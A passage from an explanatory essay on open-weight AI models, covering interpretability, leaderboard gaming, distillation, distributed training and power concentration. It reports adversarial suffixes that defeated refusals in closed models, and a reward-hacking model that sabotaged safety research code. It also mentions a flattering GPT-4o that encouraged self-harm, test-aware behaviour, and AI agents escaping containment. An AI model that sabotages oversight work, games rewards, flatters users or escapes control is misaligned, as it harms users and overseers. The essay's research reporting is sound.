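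The critics mostly doubt how much follows from this. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. The evidence so far suggests that single neurons are easier to understand than most researchers believed, but understanding them is far from enough to predict what a model will do.

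### Checking a developer's claims

Open weights also let outsiders check whether a released model is as good as its developer says. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 on LM Arena, which put the model in second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. LM Arena then tested the version people could download, which ranked 32nd.

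*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the launch. Publishing only the best of many scores favours lucky results. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor, and LM Arena disputed parts of the analysis, but the drop from second to 32nd doesn't depend on that analysis.

If Maverick had been closed, Meta could have offered the experimental version to the public, and outsiders would have had no separately published weights to compare it with. This kind of audit works best on companies that publish their weights, but supporters of openness worry most about the power of companies that don't.

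### Whether the findings hold for frontier models

A fault in a half-billion-parameter Qwen model may not exist in Claude, and Claude may have faults that no small model shows. In the Pythia family, for example, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose terms were common in the training data. This started about 45% of the way through training, and smaller models mostly did not show it.

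Some open models are now large, however. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed stronger emergent misalignment than any other open model Schreiber and Goldstein tested, and Cammarata reports similar results about neurons in Kimi K3. Few researchers have the hardware for such large models, so fewer people can check the results most relevant to the frontier.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) also gave direct evidence that some faults carry over from open models to closed ones. Zou and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, an assistant that academics had made from LLaMA, to calculate strings of odd characters that overcame its refusals. They then added the strings to harmful requests sent to closed models. At least one string worked on 87% of the requests to GPT-3.5 and 47% of those to GPT-4, but only 2% of those to Claude 2. The team told the companies before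 publishing. Vicuna's makers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why the attacks worked better on OpenAI's models. Open models can therefore reveal faults in closed ones, but researchers still have to test each closed model to confirm that it shares them.

### How many people actually look

Most people download models to use them rather than audit them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out that many would-be researchers also lack the computing power and data to study open models rigorously.

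A few capable people who publish what they find can provide scrutiny, though, even if most users don't take part. A single outside group corrected Goodfire's 7.8% figure, for example. In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles examined more than 250 publications whose methods needed access to weights, and identified seven kinds of use. They selected papers that used open models, so the study doesn't show what share of all safety research depends on open models. In interpretability, at least, researchers outside the large companies have few alternatives to them.

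Closed companies use open models for safety research as well. Shone and Dunlap studied neurons through Anthropic's fellowship programme, and one of their main examples comes from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), used open-weight models to show that neurons can help an auditor find behaviour that someone has hidden in a fine-tuned model. It also found that most of the methods tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide that knowledge instead. Anyone can test these findings on the same models, which wouldn't be possible if the studies had used Anthropic's own model, Claude.

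The danger is that people trust a popular model because they assume someone else has checked it. Scrutiny tends to go to a few convenient model families, especially Qwen, while the thousands of fine-tuned versions that hobbyists post get much less.

### Structured access as an alternative

Companies could let selected researchers study closed models without publishing the weights. This approach, called structured access, ranges from extra permissions on a public service to supervised work with the model's internals. Betley and colleagues used a modest form of it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o. Government testers in the United States and Britain have gone further and examined some closed models before release.

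Structured access has an advantage over research on open models because it lets researchers study the frontier models themselves, sometimes before the public can use them. It also helps a few hundred researchers without giving the weights to everyone. Technology isn't the main obstacle, since the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, already lets academics run experiments on the internal activity of large open models held on its servers. A closed developer could offer something similar while keeping the weights on its own machines.

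Under structured access, the developer usually decides who gets access, what they may examine and whether they may publish. It can also withdraw access, as OpenAI nearly did with Codex. Researchers who depend on a company's permission have a reason to avoid antagonising it, and critics whom it refuses have no other way to get access. A legal right of access could reduce these problems, but voluntary programmes can't. Open models are better for developing methods that anyone can challenge, but they don't replace structured access, which is better for applying those methods to the most powerful systems.

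### How far scrutiny reaches closed companies

The discovery of emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training makes a model misbehave more widely, is probably the best example of outside research changing what closed companies look for. Within months, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had examined GPT-4o's internal activity and found features linked to the effect, which they called misaligned personas. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training also began to misbehave more widely. When they asked it to help with code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Only Anthropic could run this test, because it used the company's own training environment.

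Outsiders can also find faults in a closed model by using it, without access to its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes how external evaluation of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. But outsiders could test the update only after people were already using it, and OpenAI decided how to respond.

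Public pressure of this kind works on faults that users can see, but much less well on hidden ones, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, and not at all on models that a company uses only internally. *Media Monitor* describes a series of revelations in the summer of 2026 that groups of AI agents built by leading companies had escaped containment and caused disruption on the internet, often without the companies noticing. Open-model research may help improve monitoring of such agents, but outsiders can't install monitoring tools on a company's own machines or see what they record.

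## How far open models depend on large companies and states

Nearly all outside research on open models starts from weights that a company chose to publish. If every company stopped publishing, people would keep the files they already have. Hobbyists could still compress and fine-tune Kimi K3, and researchers could study Qwen's neurons for years. But closed models would keep improving, so a four-month lag would grow to 16 months after a year, and fewer customers would see open models as an alternative. The community's future therefore depends on why companies publish and whether anyone else could replace them.

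### Why companies give models away

Publishing a model usually costs its developer money. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* points out that a company can earn more in the short run by keeping its model closed and selling access. The benefit of publishing a model depends on what else the company sells.

NVIDIA has the most obvious interest in open models, because it sells chips and open models give more people a reason to buy them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that NVIDIA has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup that announced its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that NVIDIA also has a defensive motive, because if many companies train and run models, none may grow strong enough to design its own chips.

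Other companies publish models to weaken rivals. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes the strategy of lowering the price of a complement, which is something people use alongside your own product. A company that earns money from advertising or cloud services loses little if models become nearly free, while a rival that sells access to models loses a lot.

Publishing a model also gives a company the benefit of outside research and helps it attract researchers. When Llama was the best open model, academics in the United States and China ran their experiments on it, and Lambert thinks their findings influenced later models (*Open models in perpetual catch-up*, 2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that openness helps the company attract talented people. A company can get most of these benefits while keeping its best model to itself.

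### Meta's changes of course

Meta built its reputation in AI on the Llama models, whose weights it published from 2023 while OpenAI and Google sold access to their own models. In April 2026 it launched a successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Quartz (2026) reported that Muse Spark had taken nine months to build and that Meta hoped to open later versions.

Meta partly reversed this decision in August. Five days after launching Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights, it promised to publish them. The same day, it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from the larger Muse Spark, under a permissive licence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay arguing that a few companies should not control powerful AI, and asked Washington to remove obstacles facing American open models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg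 knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggests that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, sees the release mainly as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that Meta doesn't control.

Meta released the promised weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Mac Studios with a combined terabyte of memory, enough for the 816 gigabytes the weights would take at 8 bits each. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) ranks it above GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. By Lambert's count, if Muse Spark Open and Beam did not exist, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one.

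*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, a few days before Muse Spark Open and intends to keep it proprietary. Muse Spark Open has a restrictive licence. A company that deploys it and takes in more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is legally unclear whether anyone may train another model on those outputs. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

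Meta's record is consistent with publishing models when it is behind and withholding the ones it can sell at the top of the market. Outside developers benefited from Llama and will probably benefit from Muse Spark Open, but they had no say in any of these decisions.

### What Chinese developers want

China's State Council promotes open-weight releases through its AI-Plus directive, which aims to spread Chinese models abroad and reduce dependence on American platforms (Carey 2026, *Mozilla Report*). Customers who hesitate to send data to a Chinese company's servers can run an open-weight model on their own servers.

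Export controls may have pushed the companies in the same direction. Stout reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive and former White House adviser, has called China's open-weight strategy partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls". This is plausible because a company that can't buy enough advanced chips to serve users worldwide can let foreign hosts run its model on their own chips. Ball also attributes the strategy to China's usual practice of exporting aggressively.

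Artzi sees industrial policy behind the rise of the Chinese labs but calls any account of it partly speculation, since outsiders can't tell how much the companies rely on subsidies. Lambert points out that the labs also benefit from building on each other's published innovations. That would give a lab a reason to keep publishing even without government encouragement, although Moonshot's stricter licence for Kimi K3 suggests that the company also needs revenue.

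### Who gets paid

Open models bring in little revenue compared with how much people use them. In July 2026, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, said in its first *State of Open Source AI* report that open models power "roughly a third of real-world AI usage" but bring in 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative, citing the same report, puts usage at 20%.

The two usage figures seem to come from different periods. Both rest on data from the marketplace OpenRouter. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026) identifies the third as open models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter. The 20% matches an earlier study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which Mozilla also cites. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, reports that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, and that they cost six times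 as much as open ones on average. Those numbers agree with each other:

(96 ÷ 80) ÷ (4 ÷ 20) = 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 6

If open models had a third of usage and 4% of revenue, closed models would have to cost about 12 times as much for the same usage. The 4% revenue share therefore almost certainly belongs with the 20% usage share, and the one-third figure is a newer one for usage alone.

Revenue doesn't seem to have caught up since then. On Vercel, another service through which developers reach models, open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens but less than 4% of spending in June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Anthropic's models accounted for 32% of tokens and 61% of spending, or about 14 times as much per token as open-weight models. Neither service represents the whole market. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of what the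 world spends on reaching models this way, and it attracts people who like to compare models, so Mozilla's phrase "real-world AI usage" is too broad.

Price and quality explain only part of the gap. Nagle, who works at MIT and advises the Linux Foundation, found that developers often chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Carey reports that those who had given up on open models most often cited the difficulty of integrating and maintaining them.

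Open-model developers don't even collect all of the 4%. Under a permissive licence, a hosting company can charge customers to run a model without paying the developer who trained it. Lambert explains the revenue thresholds in recent licences as an attempt to make hosts share their income. Without that income, developers have to fund the next model with money from investors, other businesses or the state.

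### The dispute over distillation

Open models may also depend on closed ones for part of their training. Developers distil a closed model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers and any reasoning they can extract. Companies routinely do this with their own models, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer. But Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accuse Chinese companies of doing it to American models without permission.

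Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July, days after the release of Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. According to Stout, Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used export-controlled NVIDIA servers accessed through Thailand. In September the National Security Agency and two other agencies made similar allegations against six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had named.

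China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the allegations were groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the United States. It had also said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. In the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) objects that the agencies' advisory gave no evidence.

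This answer doesn't address the more serious charge, that the companies used fake accounts. There is better evidence that distillation itself is widespread. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. Reuters also notes that distillation is not illegal.

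Distillation's contribution to a finished model is harder to estimate. Anthropic trained a model on the full written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, and it scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, compared with 71.8% when trained on only summaries of the reasoning (许 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). Full reasoning clearly produces a better model, but a developer that can get only summaries still ends up with a good coding model. Lambert argued in February that distillation was becoming less important because models now learn more from their own attempts during reinforcement learning.

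Anthropic's newer defences provide a rough test of whether open developers depend heavily on distillation. If they do, their progress should slow. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported a fall of around 90–99% in the data distillers could collect. Zhou describes how the company stopped some users from editing conversation histories to extract hidden reasoning, trained a system to detect bulk collection, and began charging for some blocked requests.

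There are early signs that safeguards against distillation are delaying new models. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said better safeguards were partly responsible. This claim comes from one anonymous source, and large training runs are often late for other reasons.

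### Tighter access to chips

A second restriction took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which let them use the chips without importing them. The US Commerce Department rule requires licences for large amounts of such computing. The person who spoke about GLM-5.5's delay said the rule could push the model's launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely.

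A longer interval between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If a company releases a model every 12 months instead of every six, the average age of its newest model rises from three months to six, which adds three months to the lag for its users. Releases by other companies can fill the gaps, but the new rule affects all Chinese developers that rent chips abroad.

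Chinese companies can partly compensate for the restrictions by using their chips more efficiently. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times the size. The restrictions had been in force for only a few weeks by early December, so it is too soon to know whether they will reduce the supply of open models for long. But they show that a US government decision can delay a model that volunteers around the world were waiting to download.

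### Dean Ball's argument against open weights

Ball believes that open models endanger the investment on which AI progress depends. In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, he called them "inherently decelerationist" and said that they "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on data centres and other equipment. cloudmagazin (2026) reports a distinction he later drew between adoption and development. Open models spread AI to users about as fast as closed ones do, in Ball's view, but they slow the advance of the frontier. His argument has four steps:

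1. Developers of open models soon match each new frontier model.
2. Customers then have little reason to pay extra for the frontier model.
3. Its developer can't recover the cost of training, so investors stop funding the next one.
4. Since no company can profit from AI, the state provides it as "digital public infrastructure", an outcome Ball calls "full AI communism".

Ball works for OpenAI, which would gain from weaker competition. Bedor, in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, accuses the leading labs of wanting to be toll collectors. But Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, finds self-interest on every side of this debate, including among academics who need open models for their research, so the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

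Open models catch up with the best closed models, but by then the closed models have usually improved again. Lambert wrote in February that the gap was holding at about six months, and that the best closed models kept making new and more valuable tasks possible. A company with that lead can sell something nobody else has for six months. Whether it can recover the cost of a training run in that time depends on the price customers will accept.

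Customers have so far accepted high prices. Those on Vercel spend 14 times as much per token on Anthropic's models as on open ones, and American businesses use three companies' closed models for most of their AI work. Ball's prediction could still come true if the difference in quality becomes too small for customers to notice, but there was little sign of this in customers' spending in mid-2026.

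The most criticized step in the argument is the claim that lower prices lead to less investment. Stout's main example is Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does. Linux didn't end investment in software, because companies made money from what they built on it, including Android and much of the cloud business. *Open-source communism* similarly compares models to programming languages, which Google and Microsoft give away because of what developers build with them. On this view, OpenAI can earn money from applications, integrations and tools even if the model becomes cheap.

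Artzi identifies a weakness in the comparison with software. Programmers can contribute their labour to Linux, but nobody can contribute the electricity and chips for a frontier training run in the same way. If open developers also distil closed models, they rely on work that closed companies paid for. Stout also replies that customers who switch to free models have decided that the frontier isn't worth its price. That may be a good reason not to protect the closed companies, but in making this argument Stout accepts Ball's prediction that frontier investment would fall.

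Ball's argument also has a limit. If open developers depend on distilling closed models, a fall in frontier investment would slow them down too. Closed companies would then face less competition and could charge more for a new advance, which would bring some investment back. This makes a collapse of frontier investment less likely, though progress could still be slower than without open models.

The last step of the argument, from free models to state provision, is the weakest. Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Stout points out that private companies and volunteers have supplied one such good, open-source software, for decades. Some governments already fund models and others may choose to, but nothing in the argument shows that companies would stop supplying them.

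Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that open-weight AI "probably won't be long-term sustainable". This worry is less dramatic than Ball's and seems more reasonable. The companies that publish weights must cover rising training costs from a small share of revenue, and they could give up long before investors abandon OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Training over the internet

Volunteers would depend less on companies if they could combine their own computers to train a large model. The main obstacle is communication between those computers. In ordinary training across many chips, each chip processes a different batch of text, and all the chips exchange their proposed changes to the weights after each step. For a 10-billion-parameter model, those changes take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Sending them over a one-gigabit internet connection takes 160 seconds, far longer than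 the step should take.

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this in 2023, called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It works as follows:

1. Every participating site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy separately on its own share of the data for many steps, 500 in the original experiments, and ends up with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
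3. Each site calculates the total change, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, and the sites exchange these changes and average them.
4. A second optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient. It combines it with a decaying total of earlier averages and updates the shared weights, and every site starts again from the result.

If the sites exchange data only every 500 steps, the 160 seconds of communication in the example averages about a third of a second per step. The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so longer intervals eventually harm the model. In DeepMind's experiments, eight sites using DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

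Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100 chips across three continents. The sites exchanged updates every 100 steps and compressed each number in them from 32 bits to 8, so they sent 400 times less data than in ordinary training. Nous Research followed in 2025 with Psyche, a network on which it began training Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. Nous planned to use 20 trillion tokens but used only about 1.2 trillion.

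Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind when its developers described it in March 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission, and participants earned cryptocurrency for useful updates. An automatic scoring system checked the updates so that a careless or malicious participant couldn't ruin the model. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released in 2023.

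A standard estimate of the operations used in pretraining is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. This allows a comparison with publicly funded models and with xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model whose training compute Epoch AI has estimated.

| Model | How it was trained | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
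| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Olmo 3 32B | One cluster | 32 billion | about 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | One public supercomputer | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 | Company data centre | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

Training Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much computation as training Covenant-72B. Outside estimates for closed models are uncertain, and some frontier models took less, but even a run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 200 times larger than Covenant-72B's.

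Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI also put the gap at about a thousandfold. It found that internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI thought much larger internet-based runs were technically possible but doubted they would catch up with frontier runs soon. The early growth started from tiny experiments, and sustaining it would require 20 times as much computing power every year.

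The participants aren't hobbyists in the usual sense either. In basic DiLoCo, each site has to hold the whole model and the extra numbers that training requires. Someone with a gaming card could not have joined Covenant's run, where a typical participant supplied eight of NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chips and only around 20 participants took part at a time.

Distributed training methods such as DiLoCo make it easier for outsiders to pool their chips, but they also help the leading companies get around local shortages of electricity. Large companies can use these methods with far better connections between sites. Epoch AI has estimated that a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run, larger than any so far, over about two dozen linked sites.

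Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pretraining does, because much of the work is generating answers to practice problems, which each computer can do without constant contact with the others. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, with volunteers' computers generating many of the answers, but it started from QwQ-32B, a model published by Alibaba. Later that year, Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 by training a Z.ai model on a single cluster. Even a company devoted to decentralised training found it more practical to build on Chinese weights than to pretrain a competitive model itself.

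### Publicly funded models

Public institutions are the most realistic replacement for companies as a source of new base models. Apertus 70B was trained on a national supercomputer with about 13 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, which relied on strangers recruited over the internet. Olmo and Apertus also come with their data and training code, unlike any company-made model as strong as Kimi K3. If companies stopped releasing open models, researchers could continue much of their work on models like these, but people who use open models for demanding tasks would lose a lot.

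Governments have reasons to fund open models. Lambert expects countries that want their own AI to turn to these models because they offer the only affordable way to start. According to Carey, Canada has committed $890 million to a public AI supercomputer, and the European Union has mobilised €200 billion for AI infrastructure. But most infrastructure spending doesn't fund the training of open models, and a government that pays for a model can influence what its developers build and whether they release it.

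Publicly funded models depend on companies too. The Swiss supercomputer behind Apertus runs on NVIDIA chips, and NVIDIA provides about half of Ai2's $152 million award for open scientific models. Over five years, the award comes to about $30 million a year. That is roughly what Z.ai or MiniMax spent on final training runs over a similar period. Spending it all on such runs would leave nothing for the experiments that take up most of a developer's computing budget.

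## Whether wide access to models restrains those who hold the most power

Supporters of open models accept their dependence on companies and governments because they fear something worse: that a few people will control AI and everyone else will have to ask them for it. Their argument for publishing weights has four premises:

1. Whoever controls the most capable AI gains power over people who don't.
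2. Closed development leaves that control with a few companies, and with governments that can give those companies orders.
3. Published weights give many other people comparable capability.
4. People with comparable capability can restrain the powerful.

The main difficulty is that "comparable" has to mean the same thing in the third and fourth premises. An open model can match a closed one on benchmarks and still give its users far less ability to act than the closed model's company has.

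### Who makes the argument

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes the fullest case that wide access to models restrains those who hold the most power. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for developers of frontier models and discussed licensing them. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI or Google.

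Howard argues that a capable model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people will never misuse it. A regulator who insists on a guarantee has to limit the public to a narrow, filtered service. The company's staff still have the full model. They can fine-tune it, study its internal activity and use it to build the next one sooner, so their lead grows. Other people who want power then have strong reasons to steal the weights, train their own model (Howard put the cost at about $100 million) or work their way into the companies and agencies in charge.

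Howard would regulate harmful uses of AI and require disclosure, but leave development open. Howard compares open development to the Enlightenment, when societies began to extend education and the vote beyond an elite. The argument depends on AI becoming extremely powerful. If progress stalls, Howard thinks restricting development would be unfortunate but tolerable.

Brooks gives a shorter version of the argument in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warning of a "digital feudalism" in which users can't meaningfully inspect or control the services they rely on. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) accepts only part of the argument, though it is sometimes counted on the same side. It lists decentralised control among the benefits of open release, but concludes that the risks may outweigh the benefits for some highly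 capable models and looks for other ways to spread influence over AI.

### The July 2026 letter

The argument gained much richer supporters on 24 July 2026, when 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter now hosted on Microsoft's website. Four days earlier, news had emerged that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The signatories asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models, expand access to compute for startups and researchers, and treat distillation as a legitimate technique. They warned that relying on a few closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers", and claimed that open models help defend against cyberattacks.

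More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026). The signatories included parts of the open community, such as EleutherAI, Nous Research, Ollama and OpenClaw, but the best-known were large businesses.

| Company | Signed | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | First day | AI chips |
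| Dell | First day | Computers and servers |
| Microsoft | First day | Software and cloud computing |
| Meta | First day | Advertising |
| Andreessen Horowitz | First day | Venture capital |
| Google | Within days | Advertising, cloud computing and mostly closed models |
| OpenAI | Within days | Access to mostly closed models |
| Amazon | Later | Retail and cloud computing |
| Anthropic | No | Access to closed models |

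Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) observes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. This is slightly overstated, because Microsoft resold Anthropic's models through its cloud service, but few of the signatories would lose much if models became cheap. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* similarly suggests that a company's business helps predict its position on open weights.

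OpenAI signed the letter, although Dean Ball, one of its executives, called open models decelerationist that same month. Signing was a small concession because the letter doesn't require signatories to publish anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that capable open-weight models are hard to control because a developer can't revoke or update them, a position that also suits Anthropic's business.

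This doesn't refute the argument from power, but it helps explain which kind of concentration the signatories want to reduce. They ask for competition among model developers, cloud services and chip-makers, but propose no limit on how many chips or data centres one company may own.

### Whether control of AI is power, and who has it

The first premise is easiest to defend for particular skills. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A group with sole use of such a model could break into systems that nobody else knew were vulnerable. The description is Anthropic's own, but the US government took the danger seriously enough to restrict the model.

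However, a model alone gives its owner limited power. Using it on a large scale requires chips, and governing with it requires officials, soldiers or machines that carry out orders. AI therefore adds most to the power of people who are already powerful.

Howard also describes a different kind of power, in which a company whose secret model handles most of the information people read and write could influence what they believe and censor whatever it wanted. It depends more on how many people use the model than on how far ahead of others the model is. Open models are well suited to reducing this power because even an older model, run on someone's own computer, is free of the company's influence, though it keeps whatever slant its developer trained into it.

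The second premise is true at present, since three companies supply most of the models American businesses use. But the main cause is cost rather than secrecy, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model whether or not they publish it. Howard expected volunteers to get around the cost by pooling gaming computers over the internet, but three years later the largest internet-based training run was still about a thousand times smaller than a frontier run.

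Howard also thought society had time to decide, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. That forecast now looks far too confident. Four days after the open-weights letter, employees of frontier companies organised another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,300 people signed. According to Scott, they warned that leading companies may be close to automating AI research. If they are right, Howard's fear that being ahead helps a company get further ahead becomes more serious, but so does the problem that open models arrive months late.

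### Equal weights and unequal chips

Most estimates put open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed models. Even without that lag, some people could do much more than others with the same weights.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, takes up about 375 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. That is far too big for a gaming card, but one copy fits on Apple's largest Mac Studio or on a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. A medium-sized firm might own ten such servers, while a large laboratory might have the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

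| Who | Hardware | Copies of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | One gaming card | 0 |
| Wealthy hobbyist | One 512 GB Mac Studio | 1 |
| Firm | 80 H100s | 10 |
| Large laboratory | Equivalent of 1.7 million H100s | 212,500 |

The last figure is approximate because Epoch counts other chips as H100 equivalents based on computing power, not memory. No laboratory would use all its chips this way, since it also has to train models and serve customers, but 1% of them would still run more than 2,000 copies.

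Each of the laboratory's copies would also be faster, because eight H100s together read about 27 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 0.8 for the Mac. That is a ratio of about 33 for a single copy. Across all the copies, the laboratory's advantage over the wealthy hobbyist is

212,500 × 33 ≈ 7 million

Renting open models narrows the gap between individuals and firms. When Willison (2026) wrote *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, nine providers offered the model, most of them at $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. At $4.40, $100 bought about 23 million output tokens, not counting the cost of input. A renter can use many copies at once, and no single provider can deny everyone access. But a laboratory with billions of dollars can still buy or run far more.

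The advantage of running many copies of a model depends on the task. A tenant who wants to challenge an eviction needs one competent assistant, and hundreds of thousands more would add nothing. For such tasks, published weights give an individual something close to what a large company has. But a company that can run far more copies keeps most of its advantage in searching millions of lines of code for flaws, running AI experiments or sending tailored messages to every voter in a country.

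Howard's comparison with the vote fails here because a downloaded model is more useful to people with more chips, while each citizen's vote counts the same regardless of wealth. Education is a better comparison. Wealthy people can also do more with what they learn, but few would consider that a reason to keep schools closed.

### What open models restrain

Widder, Whittaker and West make the best-known case against the fourth premise in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They examine models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power separately. They find that openness lets outsiders reuse and extend models and carry out some kinds of oversight, but doesn't by itself reduce the concentration of power in AI, because the same companies still hold the scarce resources. Companies can even gain from openness, since outsiders who build with a company's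 free tools produce work that fits its systems, and the company can use their improvements without paying for them.

Much of the evidence on open models fits this account. Well-funded companies used hobbyists' methods for reading longer texts and training more efficiently in their own models. A business that leaves OpenAI for a hosted copy of Kimi K3 will probably still rent NVIDIA chips in a large company's data centre.

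But customers gain something by switching to an open model. NVIDIA can charge a high price for its chips, but it doesn't normally read what customers ask a model or decide which questions the model may answer. A company that sells access to a closed model can do both. Hosting companies can read requests too, but a dissatisfied customer can take the same weights to another host. Open models therefore weaken the power to set rules more than the power to charge for hardware. Widder and colleagues are right that corporate control survives, but it is less intrusive.

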